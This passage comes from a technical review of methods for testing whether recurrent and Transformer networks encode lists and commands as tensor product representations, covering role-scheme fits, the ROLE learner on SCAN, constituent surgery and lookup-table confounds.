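The role scheme is most clearly undecided in the sorting row, where all six schemes score between 0.88 and 0.92. The scores are similar because the correct output depends only on which digits are present and how often each occurs. For example, the lists 3 4 0 and 4 0 3 both become 0 3 4. Bag-of-words can represent this information, and the other five schemes can imitate bag-of-words by giving the same vector to all their roles.

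McCoy and colleagues conclude that the sorting network has learned to discard most information about order. That may well be right, but the scores would look the same if the vector still contained the order in some form that the decoder ignored. A more direct test, which requires no fitting, would be to measure how far apart the encoder's vectors are for 3 4 0 and 4 0 3, and for many other reorderings.

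The small lead of bidirectional roles over bag-of-words (0.923 against 0.892) is also weak evidence that the vector preserves the order of the digits. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles encode order too, but both score only 0.895. Bidirectional roles also specify the length of the list, so they would have an advantage if each digit simply contributed less to the vector in a longer list.

The tie depends on the decoder as well as the task. When McCoy and colleagues paired a tree encoder with a one-way decoder, all six schemes scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on sorting, an even closer tie. When they paired a tree encoder with a tree decoder, tree positions scored 0.978 and no other scheme exceeded 0.249.

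### A network that no scheme fits

None of the role schemes tested fit the network with a two-way encoder and a two-way decoder well. The network copied 83% of test lists correctly, but the best scheme, bidirectional roles, reached a substitution accuracy of only 0.179. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the network may use a role scheme they did not try, may encode structure in some way that is not a TPR, or may have no robust method of encoding structure, which would also explain its mediocre copying. They suspect that 30 entries per direction were too few.

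Their other combinations of encoder and decoder narrow this down. The table gives results for copying.

| Encoder | Decoder | Network's own accuracy | Best scheme | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | One-way | 0.999 | Bidirectional | 0.992 |
| Two-way | One-way | 0.993 | Bidirectional | 0.921 |
| One-way | Two-way | 0.949 | Bidirectional and Wickelroles | 0.400 |
| Two-way | Two-way | 0.834 | Bidirectional | 0.179 |
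| One-way | Tree | 0.979 | Tree | 0.881 |

A two-way decoder lowers the scores with either encoder, whereas a two-way encoder does little harm when the decoder is one-way. The network in the third row copies 95% of lists correctly, so an unreliable method of storing order is a poor explanation for its low score. The network might instead use an untested role scheme or a code that is not a TPR. Its decoder might also be unusually sensitive to small errors in the fitted vectors, in which case one of the six schemes might be nearly right.

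McCoy and colleagues also conclude from these combinations that the decoder largely determines which roles a network learns. In the last row, for example, an encoder that reads from left to right produces vectors that fit tree positions, and no other scheme scores above 0.105. The conclusion is plausible, since the encoder and decoder learn together, but substitution accuracy is somewhat biased towards the decoder because it measures only the parts of the vector that the decoder uses.

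### Sentence encoders and role-diagnostic analogies

In the same paper, McCoy and colleagues applied the method to four existing networks that turn an English sentence into a single vector. InferSent, which reads in both directions, and SPINN, which is tree-based, both learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Skip-thought learned to predict neighbouring sentences, and the Stanford sentiment model (SST), also tree-based, learned to rate film reviews. McCoy and colleagues left out Wickelroles, which would have needed a role for every possible pair of neighbouring words.

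In the table below, the first number in each cell is the fit's error divided by the error the same method makes on random vectors. The second comes from a different test, explained below. Lower is better for both.

| Encoder | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Tree | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.17 / 0.35 | 0.18 / 0.34 | 0.17 / 0.29 | 0.16 / 0.35 | 0.19 / 0.40 |
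| Skip-thought | 0.45 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.37 | 0.47 / 0.24 | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.45 / 0.51 |
| SST | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.26 / 0.32 | 0.26 / 0.25 | 0.17 / 0.26 | 0.27 / 0.34 |
| SPINN | 0.22 / 0.49 | 0.23 / 0.53 | 0.21 / 0.44 | 0.18 / 0.49 | 0.25 / 0.56 |

The errors barely differ between schemes, except that tree positions do better on SST. For Skip-thought, bag-of-words has a slightly lower error than bidirectional roles. These encoders have no decoder that reproduces the sentence, so McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers on the original vectors and checked how often they made the same decisions on the fitted vectors. Structured roles had a clear advantage only in judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, the decisions for SPINN matched 76% of the time with tree positions and 58% with bag-of-words. *Tensor Product Decomposition Networks*, a 2020 summary by McCoy, Linzen and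 colleagues, concludes that the sentence vectors "were not very structure-sensitive".

The second test uses *role-diagnostic analogies*. Like the earlier equality for Q M Z, they should hold under some role schemes and fail under others. One example is

I see now − I see = you know now − you know

With left-to-right roles, both sides reduce to "now" in third place, but with right-to-left roles "see" does not cancel. McCoy and colleagues computed the distance between the two sides relative to the average distance between vectors in the set. The second number in each cell is the average of these relative distances over the analogies that suit that column's scheme.

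This test separates schemes that the fit did not. For Skip-thought, bidirectional roles and bag-of-words have similar errors (0.47 and 0.45) but different distances (0.24 and 0.51). McCoy and colleagues conclude that three of the encoders behave most consistently with bidirectional roles, and SST with bidirectional or tree roles.

That conclusion needs some care because the bidirectional analogies are the easiest to satisfy. If the words in an equation cancel under bidirectional roles, they also cancel under left-to-right, right-to-left and bag-of-words roles. A small distance in the bidirectional column is therefore compatible with all four schemes, and the useful evidence is in the columns with larger distances. If Skip-thought ignored order, its bag-of-words and bidirectional analogies would both hold exactly, but the bag-of-words distance is more than twice the bidirectional one, so the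 vectors must contain some information about order. The case against left-to-right roles is weaker. For Skip-thought, the left-to-right distance is 0.34 and the bidirectional distance is 0.24, while for SST they are only 0.27 and 0.25. No set of analogies holds exactly, which fits the paper's interpretation that these vectors have a weak structure mixed with a strong bag-of-words component.

The analogies also work for digits. *Uncovering compositional structure in neural networks*, a companion web page by McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, explains them using place value. Whole numbers line up at the right, so 462 − 62 = 439 − 39. Decimals line up at the left, so .462 − .46 = .392 − .39. A network's vectors for the lists 4 6 2 and 4 6 could follow either pattern.

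One can choose lists for which the two schemes predict different outputs. For example, one can start with the vector for 4 4 4, subtract the vector for 4 4, and add the vector for 7 4. Under left-to-right roles, this changes the first digit to 7 and gives 7 4 4, while under right-to-left roles it changes the second-to-last digit and gives 4 7 4. Running the decoder on the result shows which prediction is right, if either is.

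On the companion page, McCoy and colleagues report that the copying network always completes bidirectional analogies correctly. It completes left-to-right ones less reliably and right-to-left ones least reliably. This result agrees with the reading of the fits as mildly bidirectional and does not depend on fitted vectors.

The copying network also fails on most one-digit lists, even though it copies over 99% of the test lists. McCoy and colleagues suggest that bidirectional roles may explain the failures, because they give a lone digit a role that occurs only in the ten one-digit lists. Under left-to-right roles, the digit would share its role with the first digit of every list, so the network would have encountered that role often in training. The failures are helpful behavioural evidence, although a network with some other code might also do badly on such a rare length.

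### Four architectures and 600 fits

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended the comparison to lists of one to six letters. They trained four architectures: GRUs, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs, which receive the whole list at once), standard Transformers and the bottleneck Transformers described earlier. Each architecture learned copying, reversal and interleaving, with ten separate runs per task. They fitted five role schemes to each of the resulting 120 networks, for a total of 600 fits.

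Bidirectional roles fit closely in every case, with averages above 0.99 except for bottleneck Transformers that reverse lists, where the average was 0.973. Left-to-right roles generally fit better than right-to-left roles on copying and worse on reversal. Neither fit most of the interleaving networks adequately, and bag-of-words roles failed throughout. The pattern from the digit GRUs therefore extends to quite different architectures. The 150 fits to standard Transformers are weaker evidence for this than the other fits, because each vector only had to represent a single letter.

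McCoy and colleagues trained the same four architectures on sorting as well. They added an *alphabetical* scheme, which gives each letter its place in the sorted list, so the letters of Q M Z C have the roles third, second, fourth and first. Bag-of-words now provided a reasonable fit for every architecture, as it had for digits. The best schemes were these:

| Architecture | Best scheme for sorting | Substitution accuracy |
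|---|---|---|
| MLP | Alphabetical | 0.979 |
| GRU | Wickelroles | 0.935 |
| Transformer | Alphabetical | 0.871 |
| Bottleneck Transformer | Wickelroles | 0.979 |

For most architectures, bidirectional roles also did better than bag-of-words, and McCoy and colleagues infer that the vectors still contain some information about order. But the success of the alphabetical scheme suggests that the improvement could instead arise because a letter's contribution depends on the other letters present. Alphabetical roles depend only on which letters are in the list, not on their input order, so this is the likely reason if they also improve on bag-of-words. Wickelroles depend on other letters too, and bidirectional roles depend on how many there are. McCoy and colleagues also consider that the sorting networks may follow TPR structure only roughly, or may need a scheme that combines several kinds of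 information.

### Does a larger number of roles explain a better fit?

A scheme with more roles might score well only because it has more adjustable parameters. McCoy and colleagues checked this by comparing 21 bidirectional roles with 729 Wickelroles. The bidirectional roles scored higher for every architecture on copying, reversal and interleaving, so extra roles do not guarantee a better fit.

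The comparison is a less convincing test of Wickelroles themselves. They do not always determine the list, but McCoy and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because Wickelroles scored fairly well on bottleneck Transformers that reverse lists. The length of the role vectors may be a bigger handicap, since 20 entries are almost enough for 21 independent roles but far too few for 729. Wickelroles also required fitting 26 × 729 = 18,954 combinations of letter and role, instead of 546, from the same 50,000 training lists.

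Comparing left-to-right with right-to-left roles is a cleaner control because both schemes have six roles and the same number of parameters, and both can represent every list without ambiguity. Their scores still differ widely on many networks, and which one scores higher depends on the task, so the number of roles cannot explain the difference.

Neither control helps compare bidirectional roles with the two simpler schemes. Bidirectional roles have more parameters and can reproduce either simpler scheme exactly. A higher score therefore does not show that the network uses both directions equally, and a tie is not evidence that it uses both at all.

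### Is any close TPR enough?

McCoy and colleagues (2026) count a close fit by any TPR as success, even if a simpler TPR would be enough, because they did not set out to identify the scheme. They acknowledge that the fitted TPR may have more structure than the network. They refer readers to section 7.1.6 of McCoy's 2022 doctoral dissertation for more on this. The dissertation also contains preliminary versions of the letter experiments.

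The position is reasonable because a close fit is hard to achieve. A bidirectional fit has to reproduce the vectors for all of the roughly 321 million possible lists of one to six letters from 546 pair vectors and one constant vector. It succeeds on lists that were not in its training data, which would not be possible with an arbitrary encoder.

But the claim weakens as richer role schemes are allowed. If each list could have its own roles, some TPR would fit any training set perfectly, whatever code the network used. Testing on new lists rules out this extreme case, because the fitted TPR would have no vectors for the new roles. For less extreme schemes, a good score on new lists is weaker evidence about the network's code when the scheme has many roles than when it has few.

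McCoy and colleagues have not always drawn such a limited conclusion. In the 2020 summary, they wrote that a close fit would suggest that the network implements "the type of TPR" used in the fit. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, they treat a role scheme's score as a measure of how well it captures the structure of the network's vectors. The letter results support this use best when a scheme fails. We can be fairly confident that reversing GRUs do not use left-to-right roles, but much less confident that they use all 21 bidirectional ones.

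### Removing the excess structure

The most obvious remedy is to reduce the number of roles, which McCoy and colleagues propose but do not carry out. On the digit-reversing GRU, merging the bidirectional roles into the six right-to-left roles would lower the score only from 0.995 to 0.986, so six roles are probably enough.

For the copying GRU, merging bidirectional roles into left-to-right roles lowers the score from 0.992 to 0.871, and the researcher has to choose a threshold for how much loss is acceptable. A partial merger may keep most of the accuracy, but there are about 475 trillion ways to group 21 roles, so the search has to proceed step by step, and the order of the steps can affect the result. Merging also only produces schemes coarser than the starting one, so a search that starts from bidirectional roles would never reach alphabetical or tree roles.

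Penalising the number of parameters hardly separates these schemes. In the letter experiments, a bidirectional fit has about 26,600 parameters and a left-to-right fit about 26,300, because nearly all of them belong to W. The 2026 penalty on the size of the filler and role vectors doesn't reduce the number of roles either, since 21 roles can all have different values in a single entry of their vectors. McCoy and colleagues introduced that penalty to help fits extend to unseen combinations of letter and position.

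Another way to limit complexity is to require a regular relationship between the roles. Yedetore and Kim (*Implicit mechanisms for symbol manipulation in RNNs*, an undated conference poster) generate roles recursively instead of learning a separate vector for each. Each step from the left edge multiplies the role by one fixed matrix, and each step from the right edge multiplies it by another. They report almost perfect fits to GRUs that copy or reverse lists, with the best fits from the version that combined both directions by multiplication. These roles are more constrained than 21 free vectors, and the same matrices would generate roles for longer lists.

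Yedetore and Kim also looked at how the GRU computes its vectors. They rebuilt one of its weight matrices from the fitted fillers and roles and substituted it for the original. With the multiplicative recursive scheme, the network still performed well. This test adds a constraint that fitting the vectors cannot, because the roles must also work within the network's own computation. The result is only a first step, since it covers one matrix in small networks.

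Choosing inputs on which the schemes disagree seems the most dependable of these remedies. Analogies such as the one with 4 4 4 compare the network's own activations, so they avoid the freedom in W and the difficulties of training a fit. They can also exclude a scheme even when its error is as low as its rivals'. However, they need lists that the network handles well, and the copying GRU gets one-digit lists wrong, which would separate bidirectional from left-to-right roles most sharply. The researcher also has to know the rival schemes in advance to find inputs on which they disagree. For the networks with two-way decoders, McCoy and colleagues had already tried all six of their candidate schemes.

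## The SCAN network: learned roles and edits based on them

When a researcher has no candidate role schemes left to try, a second network can search for one. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2020) built such a network, ROLE (Role Learner), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*. They applied it to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, a task for which none of the six schemes used on digits fits well. They also introduced constituent surgery, which uses the fitted pair vectors to edit the recurrent network's activations.

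### Commands and actions

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN in 2018 to test whether networks can recombine familiar parts. The input is a command in a small artificial language, and the output is the matching sequence of actions. TL and TR stand for left turn and right turn.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | TL JUMP |
| jump opposite left | TL TL JUMP |
| jump around left | TL JUMP TL JUMP TL JUMP TL JUMP |
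| jump left twice | TL JUMP TL JUMP |
| jump left and walk | TL JUMP WALK |
| jump left after walk | WALK TL JUMP |

The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, with an average length of 7.25 words. Soulos and colleagues trained a GRU whose encoder compresses each command into a 100-entry vector. The GRU produced the right actions for 98.47% of the test commands.

In copying and reversal, every output item comes from one place in the input, so positions are the obvious roles to try. No choice of roles is as obvious for SCAN, where "twice" repeats the actions of other words and "after" reverses the order of the two halves of a command. A network might give each word a role based on its place in the whole command, its place within one half, its part of speech, or the word it modifies.

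### How ROLE assigns roles

ROLE keeps the formula for a fitted TPR but replaces the researcher's rule for assigning roles with a trained one. An LSTM, a recurrent network similar to a GRU, reads the command in both directions. For each word, it produces 50 positive weights that add up to 1, and the word's role vector is the average of 50 learned role vectors with these weights. The rest of the fit works as before, and training adjusts the LSTM together with the other parts.

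Ordinary roles are separate categories, and a word with half of one role and half of another would be hard to interpret. ROLE's training therefore includes a penalty with three terms. The first sums a(1 − a) over each word's role weights a, and is zero only when each word has one weight of 1 and the rest are 0. The second sums −a² over the same weights. Since each word's weights sum to 1, these two terms differ only by a constant, so using both has the same effect as doubling the first. The third term discourages two words in the same command from sharing a role.

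Soulos and colleagues tested the result in three ways. The *continuous* test used the weighted averages as trained. The *snapped* test gave each word only the role with the largest weight, without retraining. For the *discrete* test, they treated these roles as fixed labels and trained an ordinary decomposition on them. The table gives substitution accuracies averaged over three random initialisations.

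| Role scheme | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, continuous | 94.83% |
| Learned, snapped | 81.71% |
| Learned, discrete | 92.44% |
| Wickelroles | 44.00% |
| Bidirectional | 10.72% |
| Right-to-left | 6.96% |
| Left-to-right | 6.68% |
| Bag-of-words | 4.52% |
| Tree positions | 4.31% |

The snapped score had a standard deviation of 7.28 percentage points, while every other score's was below 1. The small weights left over after training evidently mattered more in some runs than in others. The discrete score is the most informative of the three, because its decomposition uses one role per word and it is still only about two points below the continuous score.

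The number of roles does not explain ROLE's advantage over the hand-written schemes. ROLE used only 16 of its 50 available roles. The bidirectional scheme has 45 roles, because commands have one to nine words, yet it reached less than 11%.

### How much of the structure comes from ROLE?

The learned scheme is also more flexible because ROLE's LSTM processes the whole command before it assigns any role, whereas a left-to-right role depends only on a word's position. The LSTM could give "jump" one role vector when the command ends in "thrice" and another when it ends in "twice". The fitted vector would then contain information about the ending that came from the LSTM's processing. Describing the result as a sum of simple word-role pairs would attribute a simple code to the GRU when much of the complexity was in the role assignment.

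This risk is greatest for the continuous version, where the LSTM could in principle give the same word a slightly different vector in every command by mixing 50 role vectors in different proportions. Choosing a single role each time a word occurs allows much less variation. With 13 words and 16 roles, there are at most 208 pair vectors, and the fit has to build the vectors for all 20,910 commands from these and one constant.

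Soulos and colleagues wrote 47 rules by hand that predict which role ROLE gives to each word. They present the rules as an interpretation of the roles, but the rules also provide a further check on the role assignment. They match all of ROLE's choices in 20,642 of the 20,910 commands (98.7%). Replacing the LSTM with the rules would therefore change the discrete roles in very few commands, so the role assignment cannot contain much hidden computation. Soulos and colleagues compare the 47 rules with the 151,688 needed to list every word of every command separately. The bidirectional scheme is a more useful comparison, because it needs 45 rules and fits far worse.

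ROLE also doesn't fit every network well. When Soulos and colleagues applied it to the four sentence encoders from the earlier study, its error was only 7% lower than that of bag-of-words roles on InferSent, and 5% higher on Skip-thought. A role assigner that could reproduce any set of vectors would have done better, so ROLE's success on SCAN reflects something about the GRU.

But a good fit with learned roles does not mean that ROLE has found the right ones. The clearest evidence is an experiment that appears in the paper's 2019 preprint but not in the final version. Soulos and colleagues built two encoders for digit lists as explicit TPRs, so they knew the true roles. They compared these with the roles that ROLE learned, using the V-measure, which is 1 when two groupings agree perfectly.

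| True roles | Encoder's own accuracy | Substitution accuracy | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Tree positions | 98.62% | 98.61% | 0.815 |

For the tree encoder, ROLE's vectors worked practically as well as the real ones, but its roles only partly matched the true ones. Soulos and colleagues fairly describe this as considerable success at recovering the roles. It is also a direct case of non-identifiability, because no one could have detected the mismatch from the substitution accuracy. The same comparison is impossible for the SCAN network, because its true roles, if it has any, are unknown.

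### What the learned roles mean

Many of the 47 rules refer to a word's place within one half of the command. In commands with "after", the last word of the first half always has role 8, and the last word of the second half always has role 46. These places help a decoder because "twice" or "thrice" can only come at the end of a half. Only the word "and" has role 30, and role 17 occurs in every command with "after" and in no others.

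From this, Soulos and colleagues suggest that the decoder could check for roles 30 and 17 to determine whether the command has two halves and which to carry out first, then look up the words in the remaining roles. They warn in the preprint that the actual decoding may not work this way.

The sketch depends on role labels that the data do not determine. Because "and" only ever has role 30, it could generally share another role's vector without changing the fitted activations, as could the verbs in the sentence templates. The decoder can benefit from information that "and" is present, but the fit is no evidence that the decoder detects a separate role.

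Other roles have no single meaning. Role 46 marks both the last word of a command with "after" and the action word in a simple command such as "jump left". A word's role can also depend on a later word. If the second half of an "after" command is "jump opposite right thrice", "jump" has role 10 and "opposite" has role 17. If it ends in "twice" instead, the two words swap roles.

Soulos and colleagues concede that the scheme is easy to read line by line but hard to grasp as a whole. They consider this a strength of ROLE, since nobody would have guessed such a scheme. They also suggest its complexity might explain why networks trained on SCAN often fail on commands unlike those in their training data. That is possible, but ROLE itself may have introduced some of the complexity. According to the preprint, ROLE's training can get stuck at a solution whose symbolic structure "is not ideal", and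 results can vary noticeably between runs.

Comparing runs would help to separate these explanations. The role numbers 8 and 46 are arbitrary labels, so the comparison would have to be of which words each run groups together, and the V-measure could measure that agreement. Soulos and colleagues report similar accuracies across three runs but no such comparison of the SCAN roles. Rules that recurred in every run would be more likely to reflect properties of the GRU, though a bias in ROLE's training could also make them recur.

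### Constituent surgery on one command

The main example in the paper starts from the command "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice". The rules give its words these roles:

| run | left | twice | after | jump | opposite | right | thrice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 36 | 8 | 43 | 10 | 17 | 4 | 46 |

To replace "run" with "look", the researcher proceeds as follows.

1. Run the GRU's encoder on the original command and keep its vector.
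2. Compute the pair vector for "run" in role 11 and subtract it.
3. Compute the pair vector for "look" in role 11 and add it.
4. Give the edited vector to the GRU's own decoder and compare the output with the correct actions for the new command.

The decoder now produces LOOK wherever it had produced RUN, and the other actions stay the same. Soulos and colleagues then make four more edits to the same vector, and the output is correct after each one.

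| Edit | Actions for the second half | Actions for the first half |
|---|---|---|
| None | TR TR JUMP, 3 times | TL RUN, 2 times |
| run → look | TR TR JUMP, 3 times | TL LOOK, 2 times |
| jump → walk | TR TR WALK, 3 times | TL LOOK, 2 times |
| left → right | TR TR WALK, 3 times | TR LOOK, 2 times |
| twice → thrice | TR TR WALK, 3 times | TR LOOK, 3 times |
| opposite → around | TR WALK, 12 times | TR LOOK, 3 times |

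The last edit is the most impressive, since changing one word alters both the number and the arrangement of the actions.

Some replacements also change the roles of other words. Changing the final "thrice" to "twice" in the original command would exchange the roles of "jump" and "opposite", so the researcher would have to subtract three pair vectors and add three new ones. Soulos and colleagues made these updates whenever the rules required them. They replaced words only with others of the same grammatical category, and they never replaced "and" or "after" because that would have changed too many roles.

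A workshop version of the paper also reports tests with random series of edits. The output was correct in 98.5% of cases with no edits and in more than 83% with any number of successive edits. The remaining failures have several possible causes. The fitted vectors are imperfect even when they replace the whole activation, the written rules sometimes predict the wrong role, and the GRU itself makes mistakes. Neither version of the paper gives a breakdown by word or type of edit that would separate these causes.

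The example in the workshop version appears to include a failure. After "run" becomes "look" and "opposite" becomes "around", the output should be TR JUMP 12 times and then TL LOOK twice. The printed output begins with TR JUMP 10 times, but then contains a wrong left turn, and its final LOOK is missing. The change to "around" clearly affected the decoder's output, but the decoder made errors near the end of a long sequence.

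### Why an edit tests use

Substitution involves the decoder, which a fit alone does not, but it replaces the entire activation. Surgery changes one part of the activation and keeps the rest of the encoder's output, including whatever the fit fails to capture.

Let F(old) be the fitted vector for the original command and e(old) the part of the real activation that the fit misses. The real activation is F(old) + e(old). Editing it subtracts the old pair vectors and adds the new ones, which gives

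F(old) + e(old) − F(old) + F(new) = F(new) + e(old)

In the substitution test for the new command, the decoder would receive F(new) alone. Surgery gives it F(new) plus e(old), the part of the original command's activation that the fit does not explain. If e(old) contained a second copy of the word "run" and the decoder used that copy whenever it was available, substitution could still succeed, because F(new) has no second copy. Surgery would fail, because the decoder would keep producing RUN. The successful edits therefore show that the decoder's output depends on the part of the activation that the fit describes, even when the remainder comes from a different command.

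The equation also makes the long series of edits look less demanding, because the intermediate pair vectors cancel. Five edits in a row give exactly the same vector as one edit that changes all five words. Errors therefore do not build up in the vector, although any intermediate output can still be wrong.

As with the toy encoder, any scheme that fits the vectors equally well should predict nearly the same edits, so surgery does not establish that the GRU uses ROLE's particular roles. The decoder also does not need an operation that looks up role 11, because it only has to respond correctly to a vector close to those it normally receives. Repeating the edits with pair vectors from the Wickelrole fit would at least show how much their success depends on the learned roles.

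### Edits to letter lists

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues returned to hand-written role schemes so they could study how networks represent structure without also having to discover the structure. They applied constituent surgery to their letter networks, using pair vectors from the bidirectional fits. For example, if a network reverses W X C into C X W, one can replace the C in the input's last position with D and check that the decoder produces D X W.

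These edits almost always succeeded for MLPs, GRUs and bottleneck Transformers on copying, reversal and interleaving. McCoy and colleagues left out standard Transformers, where each vector holds one letter, so an edit would simply overwrite the whole vector.

The higher success rate than on SCAN is unsurprising, since the fits were closer and replacing a letter never changes the bidirectional roles of the others. But for the same reasons, the edits don't help determine which role scheme is right. On reversing GRUs, for example, edits based on right-to-left roles should succeed too. Replacing letters also doesn't show whether the role vectors can be used to move an element.

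### Do the network's own operations refer to the roles?

The edits are made after the encoder has processed the whole command. Soulos and colleagues note that we still don't know how the GRU's weights build a TPR word by word, and they propose studying the vectors for partial commands, such as "jump right" before "twice" arrives. Yedetore and Kim do this for simpler tasks by fitting a GRU's vector after each item in a list.

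They propose a different procedure for each task. To copy 3 7 6, the network could work out the next free role from its current vector and bind the new item to it:

hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ ⊗ S hᵢ₋₁

Here hᵢ is the vector after item i, xᵢ is the item's filler vector, ⊗ is the outer product, and S is a matrix that turns the previous vector into the next role. After the 3, for example, S would return the role "second", and the network would bind 7 to it. To reverse the list, the network could instead move every stored item up by one role and bind the new item to the first:

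hᵢ = P hᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ ⊗ r₁

When 7 arrives, the matrix P moves 3 from the first role to the second, and 7 takes the first.

These equations lead to a prediction about the weights. A GRU's *update gate* determines how much of each entry of the previous vector to keep. Yedetore and Kim suggest that the matrix this gate applies to the previous vector serves the same function as S in copying. They successfully replaced this matrix with one built from the fitted fillers and roles.

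They conclude that the networks' processing depends on these representations "at least sometimes". The strength of this evidence depends on how much freedom the reconstruction had, because a large enough collection of filler and role vectors could rebuild almost any matrix. A useful control would be to rebuild the same matrix from an equally large set of roles that do not fit the network. If that also worked, the original reconstruction's success would be little evidence for the roles it used.

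## Hand-built encoders: binding against a lookup table

A DISCOVER fit with long enough filler and role vectors can reproduce an atomic pair code, and the same freedom might have let Yedetore and Kim rebuild almost any weight matrix. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues tackled this problem by building two encoders whose codes they knew and testing fits on filler-role pairs left out of the fits' training data.

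### How W can store a separate vector for every pair

An atomic pair code for two-letter lists of As and Bs has four unrelated vectors. A TPR can reproduce this code with *one-hot* vectors, which contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A and "first" both get (1, 0), and B and "second" both get (0, 1). The table lists the top row of each outer product, then the bottom row.

| Pair | Outer product | Column of W |
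|---|---|---|
| A in first place | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (5, 1) |
| B in first place | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| A in second place | (0, 1), (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| B in second place | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 7) |

Each outer product has its 1 in a different spot, and W has one column for each spot. W is therefore a lookup table, and multiplying it by an outer product only selects the column for that pair. The column can hold any numbers. For AB, the fit gives (5, 1) + (1, 7) = (6, 8), the same as the atomic code.

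McCoy and colleagues point out that this can happen whenever the filler vectors have at least as many entries as there are fillers, and the role vectors at least as many as there are roles. The vectors in each set can be linearly independent without being one-hot, because a change of coordinates turns one-hot vectors into any other linearly independent set, and W can compensate for that change.

A fit with this much freedom still tests whether each pair adds the same vector to the activation whatever else is in the list, and many conceivable codes would fail that test. But an atomic pair code would pass it too, so the fit doesn't test whether a rule binds each role to its filler. Analogies don't test this either, because the cancellation that Zhang and McCoy rely on works equally well if the pair vectors are unrelated. Constituent surgery also needs only the pair vectors, however the fit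 arrived at them.

An atomic code would not need too many vectors in Zhang and McCoy's own experiments. Their recurrent networks read 20 symbols in six places, which makes 120 pairs, and had 256-entry vectors, so every pair could have had its own independent direction. Their sentence template allows 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs, which makes 159 pairs.

### Which fits had room for a lookup table?

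| Fit | Fillers | Entries per filler | Roles | Entries per role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, left-to-right roles | 10 | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| Digits, bidirectional roles | 10 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Letters, bidirectional roles | 26 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Lists of five nouns, bidirectional roles | 300 | 300 | 5 | 100 |

McCoy and colleagues chose 20 entries for the digit networks in their 2018 paper to be safely above the length a good fit needed. That is also more than enough for a lookup table with left-to-right or right-to-left roles, so the score of 0.99 for right-to-left roles on the reversing network is good evidence about positions but not, by itself, evidence of binding.

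With bidirectional roles, the role vectors are one entry too short for a complete lookup table. This hardly restricts the fit, which could omit the role of a lone digit, found in only ten lists, and still store every other pair separately.

The same paper contains a better hint that the reversing network has more than a lookup table. When McCoy and colleagues shortened the filler vectors, substitution accuracy was 0.90 with five entries, 0.82 with three and 0.04 with two. Three entries are too few to give ten digits independent vectors, and the same three have to describe a digit in every place. If the network's pair vectors were random, three entries would capture less than half of the variation between digits. The network's vectors for one digit in different places are therefore probably related. McCoy and colleagues did not run the same fits on an atomic code, which would have shown how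 much accuracy three entries can reach without that relation.

### Predicting a pair that the fit has never seen

Binding and lookup make different predictions about role-filler pairs missing from the training data. Suppose the original toy encoder, which encodes A as 1 and B as 2, also encodes C as 3. The training data for the fit include CA and CB but no list with C in second place.

Fits with one-entry and one-hot filler vectors are both perfect on all the training lists, but they give different vectors for AC. The one-entry fit can learn from CA, whose vector is (3, 1), that C has the value 3, and from A and B how to encode a value in second place. It then correctly gives (1, 3) for AC. The one-hot fit has a separate column of W for C in second place, which no training list uses. If that column starts as (0.2, −0.1), training leaves it unchanged, and the fit gives (1, 0) + (0.2, −0.1)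 = (1.2, −0.1) for AC.

The fit generally has to use the familiar fillers in a role to learn how that role transforms a filler vector. If the filler vectors use d independent entries, this takes at least d familiar fillers. (The fit can also learn from the same filler in other roles, if the role vectors are related closely enough.) So if a network's own filler vectors and role vectors are all independent, the test can't distinguish its code from a lookup table, even if the code is a TPR, because W is free in the fit.

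### Two encoders with known codes

McCoy and colleagues checked this reasoning on two encoders whose internal structure is known, which they call white-box models. One was a true TPR. The other, the Atomic Pair Encoder, had a separate vector for every role-filler pair and encoded a list by adding up the vectors for its pairs.

They froze both encoders at their random initial values. Training might have given the Atomic Pair Encoder's vectors a regular pattern, in which case the encoder would no longer have been a clear example of a code without binding. They then trained a Transformer decoder for each encoder to copy the list. All ten copies of both models reached an accuracy above 0.99, so the atomic code was as usable for this task as the TPR.

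Next, they fitted DISCOVER to both encoders while withholding certain pairs from its training data. They used the same design as for their trained letter networks:

- A never appears first from the left, B never second, and so on up to F, which never appears sixth.
- A never appears sixth from the right, B never fifth, and so on up to F, which never appears last.
- All test lists have six letters, so a withheld letter is in a place that is new for it from both directions.

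DISCOVER worked well for both encoders on lists made only of familiar pairs. On lists with withheld pairs, it still worked well for the TPR encoder but failed completely for the atomic one.

The result for familiar pairs directly shows that a code with no binding rule can still give high substitution accuracy. It also suggests that making the vectors slightly too short for a lookup table does little to prevent this. McCoy and colleagues trained these fits in the same way as those for the letter networks, so the filler vectors probably had 20 entries for 26 letters. Such a fit cannot store every pair exactly, but the decoder evidently worked despite the errors.

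The two encoders are extreme cases. A trained network could combine a regular part, shared by all pairs with the same letter, with an irregular part specific to each pair. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks may use systematic binding alongside atomic codes. Testing encoders that mix the two parts in known proportions would show how strong the regular part must be for a fit to predict new pairs.

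### What a code without binding could achieve by guessing

For trained networks, the test needs a baseline. McCoy and colleagues use the list A M C D Q W, in which A, C and D are in withheld places. Suppose the fit conveys the familiar pairs correctly, so M, Q and W end up second, fifth and sixth. Suppose it also conveys that the list contains A, C and D, but not where they are. Those three letters can fill the three empty places in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, only one of which is right, so guessing succeeds one time in six.

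With n withheld pairs there are n! arrangements, so the baseline is 1/n!. This is 1 for one pair, 0.5 for two, 0.17 for three, 0.04 for four and 0.008 for five. Lists with one withheld pair are therefore uninformative, because the remaining letter can only go in the empty place.

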